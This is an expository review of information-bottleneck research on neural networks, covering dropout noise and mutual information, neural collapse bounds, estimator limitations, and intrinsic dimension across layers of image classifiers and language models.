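Dropout, which randomly disturbs activations during training to reduce over-fitting, is more common in research networks than added noise or 8-bit training. Its basic form sets each activation to zero with a fixed probability. Adilova, Geiger and Fischer (2023) proved in *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks* that this form does not make I(X;T) finite for continuous inputs, under the same conditions as the earlier theorem on deterministic networks.

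Their proof relies on the rare cases in which dropout removes nothing. If a layer has N units, the random pattern of kept and dropped units has an entropy of at most N bits. Therefore

I(X;T) ≥ P(all units kept) · I(X;f(X)) − N,

where f(X) is the representation before dropout. Since I(X;f(X)) is infinite, any positive probability makes the right-hand side infinite. With 100 units and a 20% chance of dropping each one, all units survive only about twice in 10 billion trials, but this is enough.

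Gaussian dropout instead multiplies each activation by a random number from a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance σ². Adilova and colleagues proved that this noise, and continuous multiplicative noise more generally, makes I(X;T) finite under certain conditions. The main difficulty is that the noise shrinks along with the activation, so it becomes too weak to limit the information if activations come too close to zero too often. They ruled this out for ReLU networks whose inputs have a bounded range and a bounded probability density. Later, Adilova, Petzka and colleagues extended the result to smooth activation functions such as tanh.

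Because the noise is proportional to the activation, multiplying all activations by 10 also multiplies the noise by 10 and leaves I(X;T) unchanged. Unlike with additive noise, shrinking the whole cloud of representations therefore cannot reduce the information, but moving the cloud away from zero can. For example, with σ = 0.05, activations of 1 and 1.1 differ by about two noise widths. If both increase by 10, to 11 and 11.1, they are still 0.1 apart, but the noise width is now about 0.55, so they are hard to distinguish.

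### Compression with dropout at a larger scale

Adilova and colleagues estimated I(X;T) = h(T) − h(T|X) with a method similar to that of Goldfeld and colleagues. For a given input, the activations after Gaussian dropout are independent and normally distributed, so h(T|X) can be calculated directly. They approximated h(T) with a mixture of Gaussians whose widths increase with the activations. The calculation applies to the first dropout layer because everything before it is deterministic.

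They tested LeNet (a small convolutional network) and a fully connected network on MNIST, where they reached 99% and 97% accuracy, respectively. They also trained ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, after adding a layer of 128 units with dropout before the output. It reached 94% accuracy. In all three networks, their estimator showed clear compression and binning did not.

They offer two explanations, that the loss of information may not be geometric and that binning may require more data than they had. The first is possible because multiplicative noise can reduce information without bringing representations closer together. The second is plausible because binned estimates saturate in wide layers. Measuring distances between representations in the same networks would help decide between these explanations. The comparison also depends on the new estimator, which the researchers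 checked only on simple artificial data. They describe their results as strong signs of a compression phase but not as conclusive support for the information-bottleneck hypothesis.

They also examined information dropout, a method in which the network learns how much noise to apply to each input and the training objective penalizes I(X;T). In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, I(X;T) rose and then fell when the penalty was weak. A strong penalty kept it low from the start, so there was almost no compression phase. In a network with a quarter as many filters and the same weak penalty, I(X;T) rose throughout training and reached the same final level as in the larger network. A layer can therefore end with a low I(X;T) without having gone through a compression phase.

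### Compressing the data before estimating

The amount of data needed to estimate mutual information grows exponentially with dimension. To avoid this, *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression* (Butakov, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2023) reduces both the inputs and the representations to a few numbers before estimating. If the data lie on a low-dimensional surface, replacing each point with a reversible description of its position on that surface preserves all the mutual information.

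The method is less accurate when the description omits part of the representation. Suppose a representation has two coordinates. The first has variance 100 and is unrelated to the input, while the second has variance 1 and carries all the information about the input. Principal component analysis, which keeps the directions with the greatest variance, would reduce this pair to the first coordinate and discard all the information about the input. Butakov and colleagues prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large in general, but is zero if the discarded part is independent noise.

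They tested the method on artificial images of rectangles and blurred spots with known mutual information. With 5,000 samples, a weighted nearest-neighbour estimator applied to the reduced data followed the true values well, while the standard estimators they tried failed on the original images.

They then trained a small convolutional network on MNIST, with leaky ReLU units and weak Gaussian dropout after every layer. They reduced each image to four numbers with an autoencoder (a network trained to compress and reconstruct its input) and each layer's output to four numbers with principal component analysis. The estimated information rose and fell several times, in a pattern that varied between layers, and there was no clear large-scale compression phase. The first switch from rising to falling coincided with a faster decrease in the training loss. In the 2017 account, by contrast, compression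 begins after the loss has mostly stopped falling.

This result may not conflict with the compression that Adilova and colleagues found on MNIST with Gaussian dropout, because the two studies measured different quantities. Butakov and colleagues cite an estimate that MNIST images have 12 or 13 underlying dimensions, so four numbers probably omit a lot. A layer could lose information in the omitted directions without changing the mutual-information estimate, or keep its information while the four selected directions change. The networks also had different architectures and noise levels.

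The table compares the studies. They measure information on different scales, because the noise level or rounding grid in each determines which differences between activations count.

| Network | Why I(X;T) is finite | Did hidden layers compress? | Scale tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy neurons (Goldfeld and colleagues) | Normal noise added to every hidden activation | Yes with tanh and linear units; almost none with ReLU or orthonormal regularisation | 12-digit task, layers of 3 to 10 units |
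| Quantised (Lorenzen and colleagues) | Activations rounded to 256 levels | Last tanh layer only; none with ReLU on 12 digits, small phases on MNIST | 12-digit task; narrow MNIST networks |
| Stochastic binary (Nguyen and Choi) | Random outputs of 0 or 1 | No | 12-digit task, layers of 4 to 10 units |
| Deterministic binary (Nothnagel and Geiger) | Outputs of 0 or 1 | Usually, often from a maximum at the first epoch | 375 networks on four data sets; narrow layers |
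| Gaussian dropout (Adilova and colleagues) | Continuous multiplicative noise | Yes, in the one layer measured per network | MNIST networks; ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 |
| Gaussian dropout with reduced data (Butakov and colleagues) | Continuous multiplicative noise | Several rises and falls, no large-scale phase | Small convolutional network on MNIST |

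## Whether tight class clusters mean low mutual information

In the noisy networks that Goldfeld and colleagues studied, information about the input fell as the representations of each class drew together. A theorem published in 2025 suggests a general pattern in which, with a fixed amount of noise, the spread within classes limits how much information a representation can contain about the input beyond its label. But in 2026, measurements on about 500 trained networks mostly showed more information in the networks with tighter clusters. The two findings are compatible because the noise in the trained networks was not fixed.

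### Neural collapse

The extreme form of clustering is neural collapse, which Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) described in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*. They kept training image classifiers after the networks had stopped making errors on the training images. In the last hidden layer, the representations of each class contracted towards their mean. The class means, measured from the overall mean, approached equal lengths and the widest possible equal angles. The output weights for each class came to point in the same direction as the class mean, and the network came to choose the class whose mean was nearest to the image's representation.

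With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two class means approaches −1/(C − 1). Three means form an equilateral triangle, four form a regular tetrahedron, and ten lie about 96° apart. Papyan and colleagues proved that the alignment of the weights and the nearest-mean rule follow from the other two properties if the output layer is optimal for the representations it receives.

To measure the contraction, they compared the spread within classes to the spread between class means:

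Tr(Σ_W · Σ_B†) / C.

Σ_W is the covariance matrix of the representations around their class means, Σ_B is the covariance matrix of the class means, † denotes the pseudoinverse, which exists even when Σ_B has no ordinary inverse, and Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The formula leaves out variation along any direction in which the class means do not differ. For example, if two classes have means at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and the representations vary within each class only along the second coordinate, the formula gives zero, even though the second coordinate may contain a great deal of information about the input.

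*On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* (Galanti, György and Hutter, 2021) introduced a simpler measure. For each pair of classes, it divides the average of the two within-class variances by the squared distance between their means. It includes spread in every direction, so in the example, a variance of 1 along the second coordinate gives a value of 0.25.

Papyan and colleagues trained 480 networks of three types (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven sets of images and reported the best network for each of the 21 combinations. The ratio they measured fell during training and kept falling long after the networks had fitted the training images. In 18 of the 21 combinations, test accuracy was also higher at the end of training than when the network first reached zero training error. The average gain over all 21 was about half a percentage point.

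The collapse was far from complete on difficult tasks. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) notes that the ratio in these experiments was about 0.0001 for MNIST but above 1 for a subset of ImageNet.

### A bound on information within a class

Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*, connect this contraction to mutual information. They consider the information that T carries about the input beyond what it carries about the label:

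I(X;T|Y) = I(X;T) − I(T;Y).

In the XOR network, this redundant information is the half bit that distinguishes (0, 0) from (1, 1).

To make the information finite, they add noise to the last hidden layer, T = g(X) + B·ε. Here g(X) is the representation the network computes, B is the length of the longest vector it can produce, and ε is normal noise with variance σ² in every coordinate. Their theorem is

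I(X;T|Y) ≤ V / (2σ²),

in nats, where V is the within-class variance of the rescaled representation g(X)/B. Because the noise grows with B, multiplying all the representations by a constant changes neither side. The theorem therefore concerns clustering, not uniform shrinking.

The proof starts from the fact that, once the input is known, only the noise is uncertain:

I(X;T|Y) = h(T|Y) − h(B·ε).

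The second term is the entropy of a normal distribution, which has a simple formula. For the first term, Sakamoto and Sato use the fact that a normal distribution has the highest entropy of all distributions with the same covariance. If each class is replaced by a normal cloud with the same covariance, the first term can only increase, which gives for each class

½ · Σ ln(1 + vᵢ/σ²),

where vᵢ is the rescaled variance of the class along its i-th principal direction. Averaging over the classes gives an upper bound on the redundant information. Since ln(1 + a) is never greater than a, and the variances add up to the total within-class variance, this bound is at most V/(2σ²).

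The last step can make the bound much looser, depending on how the variance is distributed across directions. With V = 0.01 and σ = 0.01, the theorem allows up to 50 nats, or 72 bits. For the same total variance, the sum of logarithms allows at most 3.3 bits if all the variance lies in one direction, and 50 bits if 100 directions share it equally.

Sakamoto and Sato also proved that reducing the variance along any coordinate lowers both bounds. However, lowering an upper bound on the information does not force the information itself to fall. Suppose the inputs of one class occupy two equally likely points, 20 noise widths apart. T then carries 1 bit about which point an input occupies. If the points move to 10 noise widths apart, the bound V/(2σ²) falls from 72 bits to 18, but T still carries 1 bit because the noise almost never confuses the points.

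The theorem's noise is added only for the analysis, as in a kernel density estimate. Sakamoto and Sato choose it small enough to have a negligible effect on the network's output. But as σ approaches zero, V/(2σ²) goes to infinity unless every class has contracted to a single point. The theorem therefore bounds how much information T carries at a chosen resolution, not the true I(X;T) of the deterministic network.

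### Training images and new images

The variance in the theorem is an average over all possible inputs, whereas Papyan and colleagues measured the spread of training images. Sakamoto and Sato proved that the difference between the two shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples per class, so 100 times more data reduces it to about a tenth. Galanti and colleagues had earlier proved a similar result for their own measure. Sakamoto and Sato's guarantee weakens as the largest output the network's weights could in principle produce grows relative to the largest they actually produce. In a deep network, this ratio can be large enough to make the guarantee weak at realistic sample sizes.

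In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and found that the within-class variance, relative to the variance between class means, approached zero for the training images but not for the test images. Nor did it approach zero for the test images in any other combination of network and data set they tried. A larger training set reduced the spread of the test images but left the training images more spread out at the end of training.

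Hui and colleagues point out that full collapse on new inputs would require even a network trained on ten examples to map every new image to exactly the right point. It would also destroy a lot of information. In their example, a network learns to sort ten kinds of images into animals and objects, with five kinds in each. If every image mapped to one of two points, no classifier using those points could name the correct kind more than 20% of the time.

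For a real network, the relevant variance is therefore that of new inputs, which falls less than that of the training images. Collapse on the training set tightens the information bound only to the extent that the representations of new images collapse too.

### Why collapse can come long after fitting

According to the information-bottleneck account, networks first fit the labels and later compress the input. Sakamoto and Sato offer a different reason for such a delay, based on weight decay instead of gradient noise. (They use the same result to explain why some networks start to generalise long after fitting their training data.)

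They studied gradient descent with step size η, a squared-error loss, and weight decay of strength μ. They proved that the training loss becomes small within a number of steps proportional to 1/η, and that the within-class variance of the training data becomes small within a number proportional to 1/(ημ). Both times also grow with the logarithm of the required precision. With η = 0.01 and μ = 0.001, and leaving out all constants, these times are 100 and 100,000 steps.

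The reason lies in the last two weight matrices, W₁, which produces the representation, and W₂, which turns it into the output. Once the network fits the training data, all the images of a class have nearly the same output, so any variation that remains within the class must lie in directions that don't affect the output. The loss provides no gradient to the parts of W₁ that produce this variation, but weight decay still shrinks them, over a time proportional to 1/(ημ), and the variation fades with them. In the formal proof, the difference between W₂ᵀW₂ and W₁W₁ᵀ shrinks towards zero, so the representation eventually varies only in directions that affect the output.

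The theorem requires a first layer at least as wide as the number of training examples, layers that never get wider after the second, activation functions with a smooth slope that is never zero, and suitable initial weights. Ordinary ReLU networks do not meet these conditions. The theorem gives only an upper limit on the time to collapse, so collapse can happen sooner. When Sakamoto and Sato trained a convolutional network on MNIST, the classes were tightly clustered by the time the network fitted the training images.

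### Redundant information on MNIST

Sakamoto and Sato tested the link between variance and information by training a network with three hidden layers of 200 ReLU units on 1,000 MNIST images. They started from weights eight times their usual size, which delays the collapse. They repeated the training with several strengths of weight decay, using five random initialisations for each.

They estimated redundant information with the method of Butakov and colleagues, which reduces each image and each representation to four numbers. Late in training, the estimate fell along with the within-class variance of the training images. Stronger weight decay made both fall earlier, as the theory predicts. At weight decay strengths of 0.1 and 0.3, the estimate fell slightly later than the variance.

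The same pattern appeared on Fashion-MNIST. In a ResNet18 trained from standard initial weights on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, redundant information and within-class variance also declined together, most clearly later in training.

These measurements support the link but are not precise. Some estimates of redundant information were negative, though the true quantity cannot be. Four numbers also leave out much of an image. As a check, Sakamoto and Sato used a second measure of dependence, the normalised Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, and it followed the within-class variance more closely. But this criterion compares the similarities between pairs of inputs with those between pairs of representations, so it may track the variance because it responds to distance, as kernel density estimates do.

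Changing the weight decay also affects the size of all the weights and which units remain active, so it could lower the information estimate for reasons other than the clustering.

Wang and Palmer (2023), in *Towards understanding neural collapse in supervised contrastive learning*, give a different argument for a link. Supervised contrastive learning trains a network to give similar representations to images of the same class and dissimilar ones to images of different classes. Two networks trained separately this way learn representations that are approximately linear transformations of each other. Wang and Palmer treated the remaining differences as Gaussian noise, which let them solve the bottleneck problem of compressing one network's representation while keeping what predicts the other's. For CIFAR-10, the optimal solution had ten dimensions of nearly equal importance, one for each class,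 which they connect to the equal spacing of the class means. The calculation concerns information shared by two representations, so it does not show that collapse reduces the information a representation contains about the image.

### Two ways of adding noise

In their 2026 study, Adilova and colleagues compared networks after training instead of following one network over time. They trained about 500 networks in eight setups, varying one setting within each setup to produce different amounts of clustering and information. To get enough variation, they included networks that slightly underfitted or overfitted their data, but they discarded any whose training accuracy was too low.

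Four setups used the conditional entropy bottleneck, which trains a network to minimise

I(X;T|Y) + β · (classification loss).

For each input x, the network computes a mean f(x) and a noise variance σ²(x), then draws T from the corresponding normal distribution. More noise reduces the information T carries about the input but makes classification harder. A large β favours accurate classification, and Adilova and colleagues used values up to 1,000. They trained a fully connected network and LeNet on Fashion-MNIST, a WideResNet on CIFAR-10, and a DenseNet on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes.

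The other four networks used Gaussian dropout with a fixed variance. They were a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, a VGG11 on photographs of house numbers, a DenseNet on CIFAR-100, and a small version of the language model BERT on news articles. To vary the clustering, Adilova and colleagues added a term to the loss that encouraged tight clusters in some networks and discouraged them in others.

Mutual information is finite in the bottleneck networks because their noise never vanishes. Dropout noise vanishes where an activation is zero, so the 2026 study needed a new proof for real-analytic activation functions such as tanh.

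The proof has to show that the average of log|f(X)| is finite for each activation f, which could fail only if the activation stays extremely close to zero around its zeros. An analytic function cannot do this because, by a theorem of Łojasiewicz, |f(x)| near its zeros is at least a constant times some power of the distance r to the nearest zero. So log|f(x)| is at least a constant plus a multiple of log r, and the average of log r near zero is finite. For example, if f(x) = x³ and x is uniform between 0 and 1, the average of ln|f(x)| is −3. The function exp(−1/x²), which is smooth but not analytic at zero, is so flat there that the average is minus infinity.

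### Tighter clusters with more information

Adilova and colleagues measured clustering with the pairwise ratio of Galanti and colleagues, averaged over all pairs of classes. A small value means tight, well-separated clusters. They ranked the networks in each setup by information and by this ratio, rescaled the ranks to run from 0 to 1, and calculated correlations over all setups of each kind. The two rankings correlated negatively for both kinds of noise, whereas they would correlate positively if tight clusters meant low information.

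| Quantities compared (training data) | Bottleneck networks | Dropout networks |
|---|---|---|
| Information and cluster spread | −0.75 | −0.46 |
| Accuracy and cluster spread | −0.89 | −0.05 |
| Accuracy and information | 0.59 | −0.17 |

On test data, the correlation between information and cluster spread was −0.83 in the bottleneck networks. For the dropout networks, a separate analysis by random seed gave average correlations of −0.51 on training data and −0.28 on test data. The test correlation varied more between seeds.

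Among the DenseNets with a bottleneck, tightly clustered representations could have high or low mutual information, and loosely clustered ones could have low mutual information too, so the relationship was also not a simple line.

The estimates are of I(X;T|Y) for the bottleneck networks but of I(X;T) for the dropout networks, because there were too few examples per class to estimate the conditional version. This makes little difference to the ranking, since the two quantities differ by I(T;Y), which is at most the logarithm of the number of classes and far smaller than the estimates.

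### Separating cluster spread from noise

A simple case explains how the sign can go either way. Suppose that, within each class, the noiseless positions follow a normal distribution with variance s² in each dimension, and that the network adds independent normal noise with variance n². The information about the input beyond the label is then

½ · log₂(1 + s²/n²) bits per dimension.

Adilova and colleagues simulated this in two dimensions, with class centres drawn at random. The information depends on the ratio of s² to n², but the measured spread of a cluster depends on their sum, because the spread is measured on the noisy representations.

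| Variance of positions, s² | Variance of noise, n² | Measured variance, s² + n² | Information per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 1.0001 | 6.6 bits |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0101 | 3.3 bits |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.5 bits |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 bits |

In the first three rows, the noise is fixed and the clusters tighten, so the information falls from 6.6 bits per dimension to 0.5. Sakamoto and Sato's theorem covers this case, as do the experiments of Goldfeld and colleagues, who trained with the same noise level throughout. The clusters in the second row are tighter than those in the fourth but carry more information, 3.3 bits compared with 0.5, because noise accounts for half of the spread in the fourth row. The last two rows have the same information, although their measured variances differ by a factor of 10,000.

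In the bottleneck networks, the noise varied with the setting β, whose rank correlation with cluster spread was −0.99. A smaller β leads the network to add more noise, which both removes information and spreads out the noisy representations. Information and cluster spread should therefore be negatively correlated in such an experiment. This does not contradict the bound V/(2σ²), in which V excludes the noise and σ² is fixed.

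### Noise under dropout

This explanation could also apply to the dropout networks, though less obviously. Each setup kept the dropout variance constant, but the amount of noise in T could still change, because the noise is proportional to the activations it multiplies and then passes through any trained layers between the dropout layer and T.

Moving activations away from zero therefore lowers the information and raises the measured cluster spread, so information and tightness again fall together. Suppose dropout with a variance of 0.25 acts directly on one unit. If the unit's activations are 1 for one class and 3 for the other, the cluster-spread ratio is about 0.31. If training raises them to 11 and 13, the ratio rises to about 9.

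Adilova and colleagues did not measure how much of the spread in the dropout networks came from noise. Running each network with and without dropout would separate s² from n² and show whether the correlation reverses when the amount of noise in T is held constant.

### Generalisation as a common cause

Adilova and colleagues propose that generalisation might influence both mutual information and cluster spread. If so, the two could be correlated without either affecting the other, and the correlation could change sign in a different setting. As evidence, they compare three groups of dropout networks. In the DenseNets on CIFAR-100, which tended to underfit, the correlation was −0.54. In the two groups of VGG11 networks on house numbers, it was 0.27 for the group with the most stable generalisation of the three and 0.37 for the group that tended to overfit.

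This is weak evidence for the conjecture. The negative correlation was measured on a different architecture and data set from the two positive ones, so either difference could explain the change of sign. The two VGG11 groups differ only in α, which scales the clustering term in the loss, and their correlations have the same sign and similar size.

A common cause should also be related to both of its effects. Across all the dropout networks, neither accuracy nor the gap between training and test accuracy had a rank correlation stronger than ±0.2 with information or cluster spread on the training data. Generalisation could still matter in a way that rank correlations over all the setups hide, for example if underfitting and overfitting have opposite effects. Testing the conjecture requires an experiment that changes only generalisation, for example by varying the number of training examples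 while keeping the noise in T fixed.

In the bottleneck networks, β is a known common cause. It sets the trade-off between noise and accuracy, and it correlated strongly with cluster spread, information and accuracy. Generalisation is at least as likely to be another effect of β as a cause of the others. Adilova and colleagues present generalisation's causal role as a hypothesis and leave a causal analysis to future work.

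### Dependence on the estimators

For the bottleneck networks, the information estimate comes from the training objective. A small additional network learns to predict a normal distribution for T from the label alone. The estimate is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the distribution of T for a given input to the predicted distribution for its class. This equals I(X;T|Y) plus a term for the error of the predicted distributions, so it is an upper bound. Adilova and colleagues argue that the error stays small because the two networks learn together, but they do not measure it.

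For the dropout networks, they used the difference-of-entropies estimator from *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, by McAllester and Stratos (2018). The estimator fits one model to the distribution of T and another to the distribution of T for a given input, calculates an entropy from each, and subtracts:

Î(X;T) = ĥ(T) − ĥ(T|X).

An imperfect model always overestimates an entropy on average. The difference between two overestimates can be too high or too low, and McAllester and Stratos say that it is neither an upper nor a lower bound on mutual information. Adilova and colleagues call it a lower bound, arguing that the distribution of T for a given input is harder to learn and so has the larger error. That is plausible, but it is an assumption about the fitted models.

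The model for ĥ(T) could also affect the correlation. In the formula that Adilova and colleagues give, it has one bell-shaped (logistic) curve per coordinate, so it cannot represent separate clusters. Suppose two classes have means at −10 and 10 in one coordinate, with very weak noise, and the standard deviation within each class falls from 1 to 0.1. The true entropy of T and its information about the input both fall by 3.3 bits. A single curve wide enough to cover both clusters barely changes, so the estimate would miss almost all of this loss. This would hide cases in which tighter clusters mean less information, which would favour the negative correlation that Adilova and colleagues found. The bottleneck estimates avoid this problem because they use a separate distribution for each class.

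Adilova and colleagues compared estimators in one setup, the ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. The CLUB estimator gave similar results apart from two outliers, while MINE, the neural estimator from earlier studies, hardly converged. They say their conclusions depend on the estimators they used.

McAllester and Stratos proved that any estimator that reliably stays below the true mutual information for every distribution will almost always return at most 2·ln N + 5 nats from N samples. With 50,000 samples, that is about 27 nats, or 38 bits. The estimates for the dropout networks were far higher, so they can't have this kind of guarantee, and their accuracy depends on how well the fitted models describe the representations.

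## Dimension and compression across layers, in image and language models

The intrinsic dimension, or effective dimension, of a set of representations is roughly how many numbers are needed to describe them. Unlike the tightness of class clusters, it can be measured without class labels, so researchers can compare it across all the layers of a network, including in language models, which predict the next token (a word or part of a word) instead of choosing among a few classes. In image classifiers, training tends to lower the estimated dimension of the last hidden layer, but in the language models that researchers have followed through training, the estimate rose in every layer.

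### Estimating dimension from two neighbours

TwoNN, a widely used estimator, estimates dimension from only the distances between each point and its two nearest neighbours. Doubling the radius of a ball multiplies the number of points inside it by about 2^d, where d is the dimension. In high dimensions, a point's second neighbour is therefore usually only slightly farther away than its first. If the points are evenly spread, the ratio μ of the second distance to the first exceeds a number m with probability m^(−d). The median ratio is 2 in one dimension and about 1.07 in ten.

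Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, compute μ for each of N points and look for the d that makes the observed ratios most probable. The solution is

d = N / Σ ln μᵢ.

Suppose five points lie on a straight line across a page, at positions 0, 1, 4, 6 and 13. Each point has two coordinates on the page, but the set of points has dimension 1.

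| Position | Nearest neighbour | Second neighbour | μ | ln μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 4.00 | 1.39 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3.00 | 1.10 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 1.50 | 0.41 |
| 6 | 2 | 5 | 2.50 | 0.92 |
| 13 | 7 | 9 | 1.29 | 0.25 |

The logarithms add up to 4.06, so the estimate is 5/4.06, or 1.23. Dividing all the distances by 1,000 would not change it, because the ratios would stay the same. TwoNN is therefore unaffected by uniform shrinking, unlike information measured with fixed bins. It assumes that the density of points is constant out to each point's second-nearest neighbour, and it underestimates dimensions above about 20.

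### The rise and fall in image classifiers

Ansuini and colleagues applied TwoNN to 14 ImageNet classifiers from the AlexNet, VGG and ResNet families, using 500 images from each of seven categories. In the VGG and ResNet networks, the estimated intrinsic dimension rose to 100 to 120 within the first 20% to 40% of the layers and then fell. In the last hidden layer, which has 512 to 4,096 units, estimates from a larger sample covering all categories ranged from about 12 in the deepest ResNet to 25 in AlexNet. Networks with lower estimates in this layer made fewer errors on test images (r = 0.94).

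The result depends on the definition of dimension. In the last hidden layer of VGG-16, TwoNN estimated a dimension of about 18, but about 200 principal components were needed to account for 90% of the variance. Ansuini and colleagues concluded that the representations lie on curved surfaces.

Training creates the profile, since the estimate was nearly the same at every layer when the weights were random. Training raised it in the middle of VGG-16 and lowered it at the end. In a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, however, the last hidden layer's estimate dropped early in training and then slowly rose, without much over-fitting. In a small network trained on MNIST digits with shuffled labels, the estimate grew through the second half of the layers, although the network fitted its training data perfectly.

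To explain the initial rise, Ansuini and colleagues added a random amount of brightness to each MNIST image, the same for every pixel. This lowered the estimated dimension of the input from about 13 to 3. A network trained on these images still reached 98% accuracy, and its profile rose before falling, unlike the profile for the original digits, which had no initial rise. They suggested that the first layers remove irrelevant variation such as brightness, so the estimate can reflect variation in other directions.

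Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, proved that the true dimension of a representation cannot rise from one layer to the next. Almost all layers are Lipschitz functions, which stretch the distance between two points by at most a fixed factor. Such a function can reduce a surface's dimension but cannot increase it. The theorem resembles the data processing inequality, and it still holds if each class lies on a separate surface. Yet in a ResNet-34, the estimated dimension rose even for images of a single class.

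The brightness experiment shows how this can happen. Varying brightness independently cannot lower the true dimension of the images, but it lowered the estimate by ten because brightness dominated the distances between images. Cagnetta and colleagues point out that stretching one coordinate enough makes any surface look one-dimensional, and that a later layer can undo the stretching. In convolutional networks they trained on hierarchical data of their own, the estimated dimension fell at every layer.

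Later work has confirmed the measured profile but not its original interpretation. The theorem allows the true dimension to fall in the later layers, but a falling estimate does not prove that it does, because the estimate can also fall when the relative sizes of the directions change.

### Local rank and the Gaussian bottleneck

Local rank measures a representation's dimension from the function that computes it, without using distances between sampled points. *Learning to Compress* (Patel and Shwartz Ziv, 2024) defines it using the Jacobian, the matrix of how much each unit's value changes with a small change in each input coordinate. The rank of this matrix is the number of independent directions in which the representation can move, and the local rank is the average of that number over inputs.

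A layer that computes (x₁ + x₂, 2x₁ + 2x₂) has rank 1, because its second unit is always twice its first. A layer that computes (100x₁, x₂) has rank 2. In practice, the measured rank depends on a threshold, since training rarely reduces the response in any direction to exactly zero. If only responses above 5 count, the second layer also has a measured rank of 1, even though it keeps both coordinates in full.

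*Rank Diminishing in Deep Neural Networks* shows that rank cannot increase with depth. Patel and Shwartz Ziv found that the local rank of fully connected networks falls in the final phase of training. They argue that these networks also compress information about the input.

Their argument relies on the case where X and Y are jointly normal, for which the bottleneck problem has an exact solution. The best representation then consists of linear combinations of X plus noise. A direction of X enters the representation only when β, the weight on information about Y, exceeds 1/ρ², where ρ² is the share of that direction's variance that Y predicts. If X has three independent directions with shares of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, each predicted by a separate part of Y, they enter as β passes 1.25, 2 and 10.

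| β | Rank of the best representation | I(X;T) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 bits |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 bits |
| 5 | 2 | 3.0 bits |
| 8 | 2 | 3.8 bits |
| 20 | 3 | 5.8 bits |

A smaller β lowers both the rank and the information, although the information also changes while the rank stays at 2. However, the table compares the best representations for different objectives, whereas ordinary training has one objective and no β. The argument also requires noise in the representation, because in a deterministic network with continuous inputs I(X;T) stays infinite even if the rank falls from 50 to 1. For data that are not normally distributed, Patel and Shwartz Ziv report experiments with a variational form of the bottleneck objective but leave the theory open.

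### Coding length and dimension in language models

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. If the token that follows has probability p, an ideal code based on these probabilities uses log₂(1/p) bits to encode it, so text that the model predicts well has a short code. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average number of bits per token. If the model gives every correct token a probability of 1/8, the code uses 3 bits per token and the perplexity is 8.

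Cheng, Kervadec and Baroni (2023), in *Bridging Information-Theoretic and Geometric Compression in Language Models*, compared perplexity with intrinsic dimension for many kinds of text, including news, tweets, film reviews and computer code. They used three OPT models with 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters and represented each text by the vector at its last token. Three of the 12 dimension estimators they tried gave no sensible results. Their main results use a nearest-neighbour estimator and take its highest value across layers.

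The dimension was usually below 100 and changed little between models, although layer width grew from 1,024 to 4,096. Text with higher perplexity tended to have a higher dimension, with rank correlations of 0.66 in the smallest model and about 0.5 in the other two. The models also adapted more easily to low-dimensional text. In the largest model, dimension before fine-tuning (further training on that text) had a rank correlation of 0.73 with perplexity afterwards.

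The study uses "information-theoretic compression" to mean a short code, which is different from a fall in I(X;T). Coding length measures how well the model predicts a text, so two models with identical predictions would have the same coding length even if their hidden layers differed. Adilova and colleagues note that the study did not estimate mutual information between inputs and representations. The study also compared texts in an already trained model, so it does not show that training compresses anything.

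Some of the correlation with dimension may come from properties of the texts. Texts with larger vocabularies tended to have a higher dimension (correlation 0.50) but not higher perplexity, so vocabulary cannot explain the link between dimension and perplexity. The correlation with vocabulary does show that properties other than predictability affect the dimension estimate.

### The high-dimensional middle layers

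Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, examined how dimension changes with depth in five models with 6.5 to 8 billion parameters and 32 layers. They used GRIDE, a version of TwoNN that compares more distant neighbours, such as the 32nd and 64th. The dimension was high from about layer 6 or 7 to layer 20 in four models, and from layer 17 to 23 in OPT. Around this peak, representations first became useful for recognising syntax and meaning and for tasks such as classifying film reviews. Models with an earlier peak predicted text better, though five models are weak evidence for a general rule.

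Training raised the dimension in every layer of Pythia, a model with public checkpoints from different stages of training. *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* (2024) confirms this growth and finds that dimension comes to peak at the layers that best predict recorded brain activity. If lower dimension counts as compression, these models expand their representations as they learn.

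Other measurements also show low dimensions and a peak. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports peaks of about 19 to 22 in six models with layers of 768 to 2,048 units. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) also finds a peak in the middle layers, with a second one near the output in some models. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) finds dimensions between 5 and 38, and describes the last layer's dimension as only a weak proxy for how well a model generalises.

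Findings on what affects the estimates are less consistent. In the 2023 study, shuffling the tokens within each text raised the dimension, but in the 2024 study, texts cut from a shuffled corpus had a lower dimension in the middle layers. Both studies included OPT-6.7B, but they used different estimators and prepared the texts differently, and either difference could explain the opposite results.

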